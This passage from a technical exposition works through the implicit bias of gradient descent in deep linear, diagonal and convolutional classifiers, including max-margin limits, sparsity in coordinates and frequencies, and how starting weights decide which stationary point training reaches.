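The shorter β is, the faster it turns in direct training, but at depth 3 or more it turns faster when it is longer. At depth 2 its length has no effect, and the equation has an exact solution in which 1 − cos θ falls exponentially. With inputs on the unit circle, an angle that starts at 143° reaches 90° at time 3.5 and 1° at time 18. In direct training, Lin and colleagues' bound on 1 − cos θ eventually falls like exp(−c√t), for some constant c. At depth 3 or more, their bound falls only polynomially while β is shrinking, but exponentially once β starts to grow.

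β shrinks first if it starts in a sufficiently wrong direction. In their experiment, a 4-layer network started at 143° from v, and its predictor became so short that training almost stalled between times 5 and 10. The loss barely moved during slow periods like this, yet the direction of β still improved considerably, so a loss curve alone would have hidden the progress.

These rates are much faster than the 1/ln t rate of direct training on a finite data set. Most of the difference comes from the data, because points near the boundary keep changing the direction of β however large its norm becomes.

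### Several outputs

A network that sorts inputs into K classes normally has one output per class. Its predictor is a matrix B = w₁⋯w_L with d rows and K columns. Column β_k gives class k the score ⟨β_k, x⟩, and the class with the highest score is the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for an input x of class y is

ln(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−⟨β_y − β_k, x⟩)).

With two classes, this is the logistic loss of the difference between their scores. The margin constraints now require ⟨β_y − β_k, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point and every wrong class k.

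There are several natural ways to measure the size of B from its singular values σᵢ:

Frobenius norm: √(Σᵢ σᵢ²), which equals the square root of the sum of squared entries

nuclear norm: Σᵢ σᵢ

Schatten-p norm: (Σᵢ σᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The Schatten formula gives the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and the nuclear norm at p = 1. For p below 1 it is only a quasi-norm, and it favours low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values.

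If the hidden layers are wide enough, the cheapest layers that produce B have a sum of squares of

R(B) = L Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L).

*Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) presents this penalty, up to the factor L, as a power of the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. With one output, B is a single column whose only singular value is its length, so the formula reduces to the earlier penalty L‖β‖₂^(2/L). With two or more singular values, depth can change which predictor has the smallest penalty.

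The formula also explains why single-output networks have rank-one layers. The product of the first L − 1 layers is a matrix even when β is a vector. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that for L > 2, a preference for small parameters penalises the Schatten-2/(L−1) quasi-norm of this product.

### Four classes, two solutions

Suppose there are four classes with one training input each, and input y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Row y of B then lists the four scores of input y. One solution places the classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. It gives the correct class a score of ¾ and each other class −¼, and its nonzero singular values are 1, 1 and 1. Another solution places the classes at the corners of a square. It gives the correct class a score of 1, its two neighbours 0 and the opposite corner −1, and its nonzero singular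 values are 2 and 2. Both solutions satisfy every margin constraint, and in both the smallest difference between the correct class's score and another class's score is exactly 1. Their penalties are as follows.

| Depth | Tetrahedron (rank 3) | Square (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3** | 8 |
| 2 | **6** | 8 |
| 3 | **9** | 9.52 |
| 4 | 12 | **11.31** |

At depth 4, the lower-rank solution becomes cheaper. How much of this carries over to gradient descent depends on the depth.

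On almost all separable multiclass data sets, training the linear classifier directly with cross-entropy provably leads to the max-margin classifier in the Frobenius norm, which here is the tetrahedron. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends this result to classifiers with an intercept for each class and a separate learning rate for the intercepts. Changing that rate has the same effect as changing the constant input that multiplies the intercepts, so it changes the margin problem as well as the training speed.

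For two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues state that the limit is the max-margin classifier in the nuclear norm. They derive this from results in a companion paper, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), which analyses the exponential loss on a symmetric factorisation UUᵀ. Soudry and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes the updates and gradients converge in direction. For squared loss, the corresponding claim was a conjecture that required infinitesimally small initial weights and steps.

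A more complete result covers data like the four-class example. In *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier whose last-layer features, the numbers its final layer receives, are free to take any values. This is the same as a two-layer linear network in which each training input has its own coordinate, because input n selects row n of w₁. They prove that once the total cross-entropy is below ln 2, every limit point of gradient flow lies along a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem. For K balanced classes, the global optimum places the classes at the corners of a regular simplex, which for four classes is the tetrahedron.

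The square is also a KKT point at depth 2, although its objective value is 8 instead of 6. It satisfies every condition with a multiplier of ½ on each constraint between neighbours and 0 on each constraint between opposite corners. Ji and colleagues found bad KKT points in their model but proved that all of them are strict saddles. At a strict saddle, some direction lowers the loss to second order, so gradient descent from a generic start avoids it. For the square, that direction adds a third singular value and separates the two pairs of opposite corners.

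**Three or more layers.** In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues suspected that each added layer would favour sparser singular values, and so lower rank. The penalty formula supports this, but it describes the layers with the lowest penalty, which gradient descent may not reach. In the four-class example, suppose a depth-4 network starts with every layer equal to the same small multiple of the identity matrix. Swapping two classes together with their inputs changes neither the start nor the loss. Gradient flow preserves this symmetry, so all the correct scores stay equal, and so do all the wrong ones. Training therefore ends at the tetrahedron, even though the square has a lower penalty. A theorem that deeper networks reach the lowest-penalty solution would have to exclude such starts, and for generic starts the preference for lower rank is still a conjecture.

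## Diagonal networks: sparse classifiers and failures to maximise the margin

In a fully connected network, the layers line up along a single direction and the whole of β grows together. A diagonal network has separate weights for each entry of β, so each entry grows at its own rate. If the layers are balanced, entry i has the relative growth rate

|dβᵢ/dt| / |βᵢ| = L|βᵢ|^(1−2/L)|gᵢ|,

where gᵢ is again entry i of ∇ℒ(β).

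In direct training, L = 1 and the relative growth rate is |gᵢ|/|βᵢ|. Two entries with equal gradients gain equal amounts, so any initial difference between them shrinks relative to their size. At depth 2 the relative rate is 2|gᵢ|, so entries with equal gradients keep a constant ratio, while the ratio of an entry with a larger gradient to one with a smaller gradient grows exponentially. From depth 3 on, the relative rate also increases with |βᵢ|, so an entry that starts far enough ahead can outgrow the others even if its gradient is smaller.

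### From (1, 2) to (0, 1) at depth 2

Take the point x = (1, 2) again, with the exponential loss and the doubled network β = w₊² − w₋², whose weights all start at α. In this network arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) changes at the rate −4gᵢ, which for a single training point is 4xᵢℒ. Let s be the accumulated loss, which is the integral of ℒ since the start of training. Then

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(4xᵢs).

The ratio of the two entries is therefore

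β₂/β₁ = sinh(8s)/sinh(4s) = 2cosh(4s).

This ratio starts at 2, as in direct training, then rises without limit because s does. If s stayed bounded, β would too, so the loss would stay above some positive level and make s grow without limit, a contradiction. For α = 1, the path looks like this.

| s | β | β₂/β₁ | Angle to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near (0, 0) | 2.00 | 26.6° |
| 0.1 | (0.82, 1.78) | 2.16 | 24.8° |
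| 0.25 | (2.35, 7.25) | 3.09 | 17.9° |
| 0.5 | (7.25, 54.6) | 7.52 | 7.6° |
| 1 | (54.6, 2981) | 54.6 | 1.0° |

The first entry, β₁, keeps growing throughout training. Late in training, the score grows like ln t, so β₂ grows like (ln t)/2. Since β₁ is then close to α√β₂, it grows only in proportion to √(ln t). The angle between (β₁, β₂) and (0, 1) therefore shrinks like 1/√(ln t), more slowly than the 1/ln t rate of direct training.

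The weights take even longer to separate when the inputs are similar in size. In general, βᵢ grows like ln t raised to the power |xᵢ|/|x_max|, where x_max is the largest input in absolute value. For x = (1, 1.1), this power is 0.91 for β₁, which is still only a tenth of β₂ when β₂ reaches 10¹¹ times α².

The value of α affects the path but not its endpoint. Moroshko and colleagues contrast this with regression, where the ℓ1 solution appears only as α goes to zero. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) finds that adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights with a small coefficient λ, can cause a sharp switch from the ℓ2 to the ℓ1 max-margin classifier around time (ln α)/λ when α is large. The ℓ1 part of that result requires training to reach a global optimum of the parameter problem.

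### Several training points

With more than one training point, let Sᵢ be entry i of the negative gradient −∇ℒ(β), accumulated over training. The same calculation gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Sᵢ).

Once |Sᵢ| is large, |βᵢ| is close to α² exp(4|Sᵢ|). If β converges in direction, its i-th entry can therefore be nonzero in the limiting direction only if |Sᵢ| stays within a bounded distance of the largest absolute entry of S. When S is divided by that largest absolute entry, each entry of the result tends to +1 or −1, matching the sign of βᵢ, wherever the limiting direction is nonzero. The other entries lie between −1 and 1 in the limit.

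S is also a sum of the signed training points, each weighted by its accumulated loss. As β grows, the support vectors account for nearly all of this sum. The limit of the scaled S therefore satisfies the KKT conditions of the ℓ1 max-margin problem. That problem is convex, so the limiting direction is optimal. For this network, the horizon-function theorem of Pesme and colleagues implies the same conclusion, and also that the direction converges, provided the ℓ1 problem has a unique solution.

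Suppose the signed points are (1, 0, c) and (0, 1, c), where c is positive. By symmetry, both points accumulate the same loss s. The third input appears in both, so S = s(1, 1, 2c). If c is above ½, the third entry of β dominates and the limiting direction is (0, 0, 1), even when the third input is not the largest in either point, as with c = 0.8. If c is below ½, the limiting direction is (1, 1, 0).

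The ℓ1 norm gives the same threshold. Both β = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 0, 1/c) score 1 on both points; the first has ℓ1 norm 2 and the second has ℓ1 norm 1/c. Direct training converges to the direction of the sum of the two points, (1, 1, 2c), so it uses all three inputs at every positive c.

When the ℓ1 max-margin problem has a unique solution, that solution has at most as many nonzero entries as there are support vectors. If it had more, moving the nonzero entries in some direction would leave every support vector's score unchanged. A small step in that direction or the opposite one would not increase the ℓ1 norm, which contradicts uniqueness. A classifier with 1,000 inputs trained on 20 points therefore has at most 20 nonzero weights in the limit.

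The sparsity applies only to the input coordinates. Rotating the data also rotates the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, but not the ℓ1 classifier. If we rotate the point (1, 2) by 45° to about (−0.71, 2.12), the diagonal network again converges to (0, 1). Rotating this classifier back gives the direction (1, 1), which differs from the (0, 1) the network learned from the original point.

### What the general theorems assume

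For depth L, the limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖β‖_{2/L} subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

At depth 2 this is the convex ℓ1 problem, so a stationary point is a global optimum, but this is not guaranteed at greater depth.

Gunasekar and colleagues state this result formally for convolutional networks, whose frequencies behave like the coordinates of a diagonal network. They make the same convergence assumptions as in their theorem about w. Yun and colleagues prove the result for diagonal networks as well. They also prove that the loss converges if, in every coordinate, the squared starting weight in each earlier layer exceeds the squared starting weight in the last layer by at least some λ > 0.

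The conservation law explains why this condition suffices. It preserves the differences between squared weights, so no earlier weight can ever come closer to zero than √λ. The gradient with respect to the last layer is gᵢ times the product of the earlier weights, so its length is at least λ^((L−1)/2)‖∇ℒ(β)‖₂. If γ is the largest ℓ2 margin, the length of ∇ℒ(β) is at least γℒ under the exponential loss. The loss therefore obeys

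dℒ/dt ≤ −λ^(L−1)γ²ℒ²,

and it cannot exceed 1/(λ^(L−1)γ²t). The number λ can be as small as one likes.

The version that Yun and colleagues published in 2021 claimed that the theorem did not need the gradient to converge in direction. They later found an error in that argument, restored the assumption and left its removal to future work. For diagonal networks, the general theorem on convergence to a KKT point fills the gap. Write s = Σₙ αₙzₙ as before. In each coordinate the KKT conditions are

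w_lᵢ = sᵢ × (the product of the other layers' weights in coordinate i).

Multiplying both sides by w_lᵢ gives w_lᵢ² = sᵢβᵢ for every layer l. All the weights in a coordinate therefore have magnitude |βᵢ|^(1/L), and wherever βᵢ is nonzero,

sᵢ = sign(βᵢ)|βᵢ|^(2/L−1).

Up to a constant factor, this is the stationarity condition of the ℓ_(2/L) problem. At depth 3 or more, it does not restrict sᵢ where βᵢ is zero, so nothing else needs checking.

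At depth 2, zero entries also need |sᵢ| ≤ 1, and the argument with S supplies this without assuming that the gradient's direction converges. For the product form βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the path is

βᵢ = ¼[(uᵢ + vᵢ)² exp(2Sᵢ) − (uᵢ − vᵢ)² exp(−2Sᵢ)],

with the starting values of uᵢ and vᵢ on the right. If |uᵢ| and |vᵢ| differ at the start, βᵢ can grow in either direction, and the argument applies unchanged. If uᵢ = vᵢ, βᵢ can never become negative, and if uᵢ = −vᵢ, it can never become positive.

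Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, prove the depth-2 result for the logistic loss and two layers with the same initial weights, assuming that the loss tends to zero and β converges in direction. They mainly study sharpness-aware minimisation, which evaluates each gradient at a slightly perturbed point and reduces to gradient descent when the perturbation is zero.

### Depth 3: the start can decide the classifier

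Return to the point (1, 2) and let all three layers of a depth-3 diagonal network start at the same positive vector a = (a₁, a₂). The layers remain equal, so βᵢ = aᵢ³, and gradient flow gives

daᵢ/dt = xᵢℒaᵢ².

In terms of the accumulated loss s, the solution is

1/aᵢ = 1/aᵢ(0) − xᵢs.

Each aᵢ would become infinite when s reaches 1/(xᵢaᵢ(0)), and this value is lowest for the coordinate with the largest xᵢaᵢ(0). As s approaches the lowest value, that coordinate goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero, so s never exceeds that value. The approach takes infinitely long in ordinary training time, and every other coordinate stays bounded.

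If training starts at a = (1, 1), the second coordinate dominates because 2 × 1 is larger than 1 × 1. If it starts at a = (3, 1), the first coordinate dominates because 1 × 3 is larger than 2 × 1.

| Start of each layer | Starting β | Limiting direction | Limit of the losing coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | β₁ → 8 |
| (1.9, 1) | (6.86, 1) | (0, 1) | β₁ → 54,872 |
| (2, 1) | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | none |
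| (2.1, 1) | (9.26, 1) | (1, 0) | β₂ → 9,261 |
| (3, 1) | (27, 1) | (1, 0) | β₂ → 27 |

These limits are the three stationary points found earlier for this data set. Starting at (3, 1) leads to (1, 0), although (0, 1) has a lower penalty. The solution (1, 0) is still a local optimum of the parameter problem, because small weights δ in all three layers of the second coordinate add 3δ² to the sum of squares but only 2δ³ to the score.

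Starting closer to zero does not help, because multiplying all the starting weights by the same constant leaves the order of the products xᵢaᵢ(0) unchanged. For example, a = (0.003, 0.001) also ends at (1, 0).

The same dependence appears in regression with squared loss. Yun and colleagues start every layer except the last at αη, where η is a fixed vector, and the last at zero. As α goes to zero, the trained network approaches the solution that minimises Σᵢ |βᵢ|/|ηᵢ|^(L−2) among those that fit the data exactly. With the single data point (1, 2), a target of 1 and depth 3, η = (1, 1) leads to β = (0, 0.5) and η = (3, 1) leads to β = (1, 0), so the same coordinates are nonzero as in classification. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also obtains a modified ℓ1 norm for deep diagonal networks with squared loss and infinitesimal initial weights.

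For general depth, 1/aᵢ^(L−2) falls linearly in s, and the winner is the coordinate with the largest xᵢaᵢ(0)^(L−2). Moon and colleagues derive a rule of this form for sharpness-aware minimisation, with gradient flow as the case of zero perturbation. At depth 2 the exponent is zero, so the starting weights don't affect which coordinate wins. As depth increases, they matter more relative to the data. The next table shows how much larger β₁ must be than β₂ at the start for the first coordinate to win on the point (1, 2), and the probability of this if the starting values of a₁ and a₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

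| Depth | Starting β₁/β₂ must exceed | Probability of ending at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no value is enough | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 2.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.46 |

In very deep networks, the coordinate that starts larger nearly always wins, whatever the data favour.

### A sparser optimum that training misses

With several training points, a deep diagonal network can miss the best classifier even if all its weights start equal. For the earlier points (1, 0, c) and (0, 1, c) with c = 0.4, the optimal classifier at depth 2 is (1, 1, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 2, compared with 2.5 for (0, 0, 2.5). At depth 3, the penalty 3Σᵢ|βᵢ|^(2/3) is lower for (0, 0, 2.5), because concentrating a given total weight in one entry reduces this penalty.

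| Penalty at depth | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | **4** | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | **5.53** |

If every weight starts at 1, gradient flow at depth 3 gives 1/a₁ = 1/a₂ = 1 − s and 1/a₃ = 1 − 0.8s. The first two coordinates go to infinity as s approaches 1, while a₃ never exceeds 5. Training therefore ends at (1, 1, 0), the solution with the higher penalty. It would end at (0, 0, 1) only if the third coordinate's weights started more than 1.25 times as large as the others.

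In this example, gradient flow does not find sparser classifiers as the network gets deeper, although the formula ‖β‖_{2/L} suggests that it should. The penalty describes which solutions training can end at, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches.

With one training point and d nonzero inputs, the ℓ_(2/L) problem at depth 3 or more has a stationary point for every nonempty set of coordinates. That makes 2^d − 1 in total, or more than a million with 20 inputs. If the layers start equal and positive and the inputs are positive, gradient flow ends at a point with a single nonzero entry, unless two or more coordinates tie for the largest xᵢaᵢ(0)^(L−2). With 20 inputs and no tie, these runs can therefore end at 20 different classifiers.

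### Limits that are not even local optima

The endpoint (1, 0) in the depth-3 example is at least a local optimum, but Vardi and colleagues constructed initialisations from which gradient flow ends at a KKT point that is not even locally optimal.

Their depth-2 example uses the point (1, 2) and starts both layers at (1, 0), so the second coordinate's weights stay at zero and training converges in direction to u = v = (1, 0). These weights give the point a score of 1, and their squares sum to 2. For any small ε > 0, however, setting both layers to (√(1−ε), √(ε/2)) also gives a score of exactly 1, with a sum of squares of only 2 − ε.

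A stuck network can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. If the training point is (1, M), the stuck network still needs a sum of squares of 2 to reach a score of 1, while the optimum needs only 2/M.

At depth 3 or more, training can fail to reach a local optimum even when no weights are zero. Vardi and colleagues train on the single point (1, 1) and start every layer at (1, 1). The data and weights are symmetric in the two coordinates, so the coordinates stay equal and training ends at β = (0.5, 0.5). Moving a little weight from one coordinate to the other keeps the score at 1 but lowers the penalty, because |βᵢ|^(2/L) is concave on each side of zero. At depth 3, the penalty is 3.78 at (0.5, 0.5), 3.67 at (0.75, 0.25) and 3.00 at (1, 0). At depth 2, all three have the same penalty, so the symmetric solution is optimal.

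### What Vardi and colleagues could still guarantee

For depth 2, Vardi and colleagues prove that the limit is a global optimum if every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights in the limiting direction. The theorem allows missing connections but not shared weights. For a diagonal network, it implies that β reaches the ℓ1 maximum margin under this condition. This follows from the KKT conditions because, if every βᵢ is nonzero, every sᵢ must equal the sign of βᵢ, and there are no zero entries to check.

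They argue that the assumption is reasonable because in practice gradient descent often ends at networks without zero-weight units. For diagonal networks, though, the assumption rules out every sparse classifier. On the point (1, 2), for example, a normal start leads to (0, 1), which is globally optimal, but the theorem does not apply because the first unit's weights are zero in the limiting direction. When the ℓ1 problem has a unique solution, that solution has at most as many nonzero entries as there are support vectors, so the theorem can apply only if there are at least as many training points as inputs. In the overparametrised case, one has to rely on the path of S instead.

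At greater depth, the only remaining guarantee is that each layer is optimal when the others are fixed. This holds for any linear network whose loss becomes small enough, because the scores are linear in each layer when the others are fixed. The problem for that layer is therefore convex, and its KKT conditions are sufficient for optimality. In the symmetric depth-3 example, with two layers fixed at their limiting values, the problem for the third is to minimise v₁² + v₂² subject to a lower bound on v₁ + v₂, and the solution has v₁ = v₂. But layer-by-layer optimality does not distinguish good limits from bad ones, since for the point (1, 2) the solutions in directions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (8, 1) all have this property.

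### How likely the bad cases are

Vardi and colleagues chose the initial weights in their linear counterexamples by hand and did not estimate how likely random weights are to lead to such limits. Their only result showing that this happens with positive probability is for a nonlinear network.

For a single training point, the answer follows from the explicit paths. At depth 2, the second coordinate fails on the point (1, 2) only if u₂ + v₂ is zero at the start. At depth 3 with equal positive layers, training on (1, 1) stays symmetric only if a₁ and a₂ start equal. Both conditions have probability zero when the initial weights are random, independent and continuously distributed.

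Vardi and colleagues note that their counterexamples still hold after small changes to the data, although at depth 3 the initialisation must change too. For the data point (1, 1.01), layers initialised at (1.01, 1) keep the two coordinates in a fixed ratio, but layers initialised at (1, 1) converge in direction to (0, 1).

A run that starts near the symmetric case can still look stuck for any feasible length of training. With the point (1, 1) and all three layers starting at (1, 1.01), β₂ eventually dominates, but β₁ also rises towards about 1.03 million. At a loss of 10⁻³⁰⁰, β₂ is only 1.23 times as large as β₁.

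A more ordinary failure is to end at a local optimum that is not the global one. On the point (1, 2) at depth 3, this happened with probability 0.25 for uniform starts with equal layers. The layers need not start equal, because small changes to the weights do not affect which coordinate comes to dominate when one has a clear lead. Any random start whose density is positive everywhere therefore has a positive chance of ending at the local optimum (1, 0).

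## Convolutional networks: classifiers sparse in frequency

Diagonal networks favour classifiers with few nonzero weights because each input coordinate has its own parameters. In a convolutional network, every filter weight affects every coordinate, but each frequency of the input has its own parameters, so the same dynamics produce classifiers with few nonzero frequency components.

### From coordinates to waves

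The discrete Fourier transform, which appeared earlier in the formula for the implied penalty, writes a list of d numbers as a sum of waves:

x[j] = (1/√d) Σₖ x̂[k] exp(2πijk/d).

Wave k completes k cycles over the length of the list. Wave 0 is constant, and if d is even, wave d/2 alternates in sign. The coefficients of the other waves are complex numbers. When x is real, x̂[k] and x̂[d − k] are complex conjugates, and their waves add up to one real wave whose height and position depend on the magnitude and phase of x̂[k].

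For example, (5, 3, −3, −1) is the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) plus the wave (4, 2, −4, −2), and its coefficients are 2, 4 − 2i, 0 and 4 + 2i.

If the input to a convolutional layer is the single wave exp(2πijk/d), output entry j is

(1/√d) Σₘ w[m] exp(2πi(j + m)k/d) = exp(2πijk/d) · ŵ[k]*,

where m runs from 0 to d − 1 and the star marks the complex conjugate. The layer returns the same wave multiplied by a number. Several layers multiply it by several numbers, which gives the earlier formula β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k]⋯ŵ_L[k]. This is a diagonal network with complex weights.

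Gunasekar and colleagues show that the equivalence also holds for training. The Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, so it turns each gradient step on the filters, whatever its size, into exactly the corresponding gradient step on the diagonal network.

### The limit theorems

For a full-width convolutional network of depth 2, the limiting direction is that of the solution to

minimise ‖β̂‖₁ subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

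At depth L, ‖β̂‖_{2/L} replaces the ℓ1 norm, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. Both results are for the exponential loss and hold for almost all separable data sets and almost all starting weights, if the steps are small enough. Gunasekar and colleagues make the same three convergence assumptions as in their theorem about w, and also assume that the phase of every β̂[k] converges, even if that frequency is absent from the limiting direction.

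The phase matters in the depth-2 proof. Let ẑ[k] be coefficient k of −∇ℒ(β). Under gradient flow,

dŵ₁[k]/dt = ẑ[k] ŵ₂[k]* and dŵ₂[k]/dt = ẑ[k] ŵ₁[k]*.

If ẑ[k] has a fixed phase φ, the combination exp(−iφ)ŵ₁[k] + ŵ₂[k]* grows exponentially at the rate |ẑ[k]|, just as uᵢ + vᵢ did in the diagonal network. Frequencies with a larger gradient therefore outgrow the rest, which proves that the limit is optimal and not merely stationary. But if the phase keeps changing, the fastest-growing combination does too, so the argument from the accumulated gradient S, which made this assumption unnecessary for diagonal networks, does not carry over directly.

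For gradient flow at depth 3 or more, the general theorem on convergence to a KKT point replaces the assumptions about phases and gradients once the loss is small enough, as it did for diagonal networks. The KKT conditions here imply |ŵ_l[k]|² = ŝ[k]β̂[k]* for every layer, where ŝ is the transform of Σₙ αₙzₙ. Wherever β̂[k] ≠ 0, this equation fixes both the phase and the magnitude of ŝ[k], as the ℓ_(2/L) problem requires.

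With a single training point, the phases of ẑ are always those of the point itself, so the depth-2 network converges to a classifier that contains only the point's strongest frequency. For the point (5, 3, −3, −1) with label +1, the wave's coefficients have magnitude 4.47 and the constant's has magnitude 2, so the network converges to the wave's direction, (2, 1, −2, −1). Direct training converges to the direction (5, 3, −3, −1) and the diagonal network to (1, 0, 0, 0).

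With several points, the depth-2 solution, if it is unique, contains at most as many waves as there are support vectors, for the same reason that limits the nonzero weights of a diagonal network. (A conjugate pair counts as one wave.)

A linear classifier that uses few frequencies generally has many nonzero weights. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) connects this to an uncertainty principle: the number of nonzero entries of β times the number of nonzero entries of β̂ is at least d. A classifier with 1,000 inputs and ten nonzero Fourier coefficients must therefore have at least 100 nonzero weights.

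### Why (1, 2) leads to (1, 1)

With two inputs there are only two frequencies, both with real coefficients. For the point (1, 2), the constant coefficient is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and the alternating one is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71. Rotating the point by 45° in the section on diagonal networks gave these numbers in the opposite order, and the outcome is the same.

Suppose the filter starts at (√2, 0), which passes the input through unchanged, and the final weights start at zero. In terms of the accumulated loss s, the formula for depth-2 diagonal networks gives

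β̂[0] = ½ sinh(3√2 s) and β̂[1] = −½ sinh(√2 s).

| Loss | β | β₂/β₁ | Angle to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | near (0, 0) | 2.00 | 18.4° |
| 0.09 | (0.57, 0.94) | 1.65 | 13.8° |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | (3.13, 3.96) | 1.27 | 6.7° |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | (70.0, 72.6) | 1.04 | 1.0° |

The alternating part never stops growing, but eventually it grows only like the cube root of the constant part.

At depth 3, the starting weights can reverse this. Suppose all three layers start with the same weights, with constant component a and alternating component −b, where a and b are positive. By the rule for deep diagonal networks, β converges to the constant direction if 3a > b and to the alternating direction (−1, 1) if b > 3a. The alternating direction also classifies the point correctly, but its implied penalty at a score of 1 is 3.78, compared with 1.82 for (⅓, ⅓).

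### Choosing what is sparse

Yun and colleagues treat diagonal and convolutional networks as cases of one construction. At depth 2 they write the output as v₁ᵀM(x)v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the layers' weights and M(x) is a matrix whose entries are linear in the input. A diagonal network has the input along the diagonal of M(x), and a convolutional network has shifted copies of the input as rows. Their main assumption is that

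M(x) = U₁ diag(Sx) U₂ᵀ,

where S, U₁ and U₂ do not depend on x, and the columns of U₁ and of U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Deeper networks satisfy an analogous condition on an array with L indices, the data tensor.

In the coordinates given by U₁ and U₂, this is a diagonal network with input Sx. Its predictor is therefore β = Sᵀρ, where ρ is a stationary point of

minimise ‖ρ‖_{2/L} subject to yₙ⟨ρ, Sxₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

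S is the identity for diagonal networks and a multiple of the Fourier transform for full-width convolutional ones. Yun and colleagues point out that one can also choose the kind of sparsity first and then design a network that produces it.

For instance, S can be chosen to favour classifiers whose weights change value only a few times along the list. Entry j of Sx is then the sum of the inputs from position j to the end. With this choice, ρ contains the first weight and the differences between neighbouring weights, and a depth-2 network minimises the sum of their absolute values. On the point (−1, 1, 5, 4), the entries of Sx are (9, 10, 9, 4). The second is largest, so ρ converges to the direction (0, 1, 0, 0) and β to (0, 1, 1, 1). A diagonal network trained on the original inputs would converge to the direction (0, 0, 1, 0).

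Diagonal networks are guaranteed to reach zero loss if every earlier layer starts larger than the last in each coordinate. The same condition works for convolutional networks, with frequencies as the coordinates. Training can therefore fail even if the filter has no zero weights, because the filter can still be zero at some frequency. With two inputs, for example, the filter (1, 1) has no alternating component. If the final weights start at zero and the training point is (1, −1), which has no constant component, every gradient is zero and the loss stays at 1.

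For the whole class of networks, the corrected theorem also assumes that ∇ℒ(β) converges in direction, because the relative weights of the support vectors could keep changing even if β converges in direction.

### Filters narrower than the input

Practical filters cover only a few neighbouring inputs. A filter of size K < d has too few weights to set all its frequencies independently, so the reduction to a diagonal network fails. But for two layers and one training point, Yun and colleagues can find the limit without assuming convergence. A single point has a single matrix M(x), and every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so the network acts like a diagonal one whose inputs are the singular values. Under the corresponding condition on the initial weights, the limiting classifier uses only the component with the largest singular value.

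For K = 1 the filter is just a number, and β converges to the direction of the signed training point, as in direct training. For K = 2, let x← and x→ be the signed point x shifted by one place to the left and right, with wrap-around. The rows of M(x) are proportional to x and x←, which have the same length, so the filter converges to the direction (1, 1) if ⟨x, x←⟩ is positive and (1, −1) if it is negative, up to sign. The limiting direction of β is then

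2x + x← + x→ or 2x − x← − x→.

The first smooths the training point and the second sharpens its changes. For the point (1, 2), where K = 2 is full width, the formula gives (6, 6), which agrees with the Fourier argument.

The same theorem gives the following limits for (5, 3, −3, −1). The last column is the smallest sum of squared parameters needed to reach a score of 1.

| Filter size | Limiting filter, up to scale | Limiting direction of β | Sum of squares |
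|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (5, 3, −3, −1) | 0.603 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 2, −1, 0) | 0.577 |
| 3 | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 1, −2, −1) | 0.447 |
| 4 | a wave of period 4 | (2, 1, −2, −1) | 0.447 |

As the filter size increases, the classifier does not move steadily from the first answer to the last. A filter of size 2 cannot isolate the period-4 wave, and averaging neighbours makes the constant part of β relatively stronger than it is in the input. A filter of size 3 is enough to remove the constant part.

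For several training points, the different matrices M(xₙ) generally have different singular vectors, and there is no comparable limit theorem. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, instead work out the implied penalty for two layers and any K. It is always a norm, and a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem, computes it efficiently. For K = 1 it equals 2√d‖β‖₂, and for K = d it is 2‖β̂‖₁. For K = 2 it is

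R(β) = 2√d · √( inf_α Σₖ |β̂[k]|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/d)) ),

where α ranges between −1 and 1. A positive α makes low frequencies cheaper and a negative one makes high frequencies cheaper, with neighbouring frequencies getting similar discounts. The minimisation picks whichever α suits β best.

Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a simpler closed form unlikely even at K = 2, and *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) still describes closed forms for narrow filters as elusive. But the penalty has simple bounds. It is at most 2√d‖β‖₂ and at least 1/√K times that, so with filters of size 3 it is between 58% and 100% of this multiple of the ℓ2 norm, however long the input is. The penalty is also at least 2‖β̂‖₁, and at most √2 times that if the filter covers at least half the input.

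### More filters and more input channels

Convolutional layers usually apply many filters in parallel, each of which produces an output channel. For two-layer networks whose inputs have a single channel, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for any given filter size, adding more filters doesn't change the penalty on any predictor.

At the optimum, only the sum of the filters' squared magnitudes at each frequency matters. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a single filter of the same size can always reproduce these sums. For example, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) together have the same total squared magnitude at each frequency as the filter (2, 0), and the same sum of squared weights, 4.

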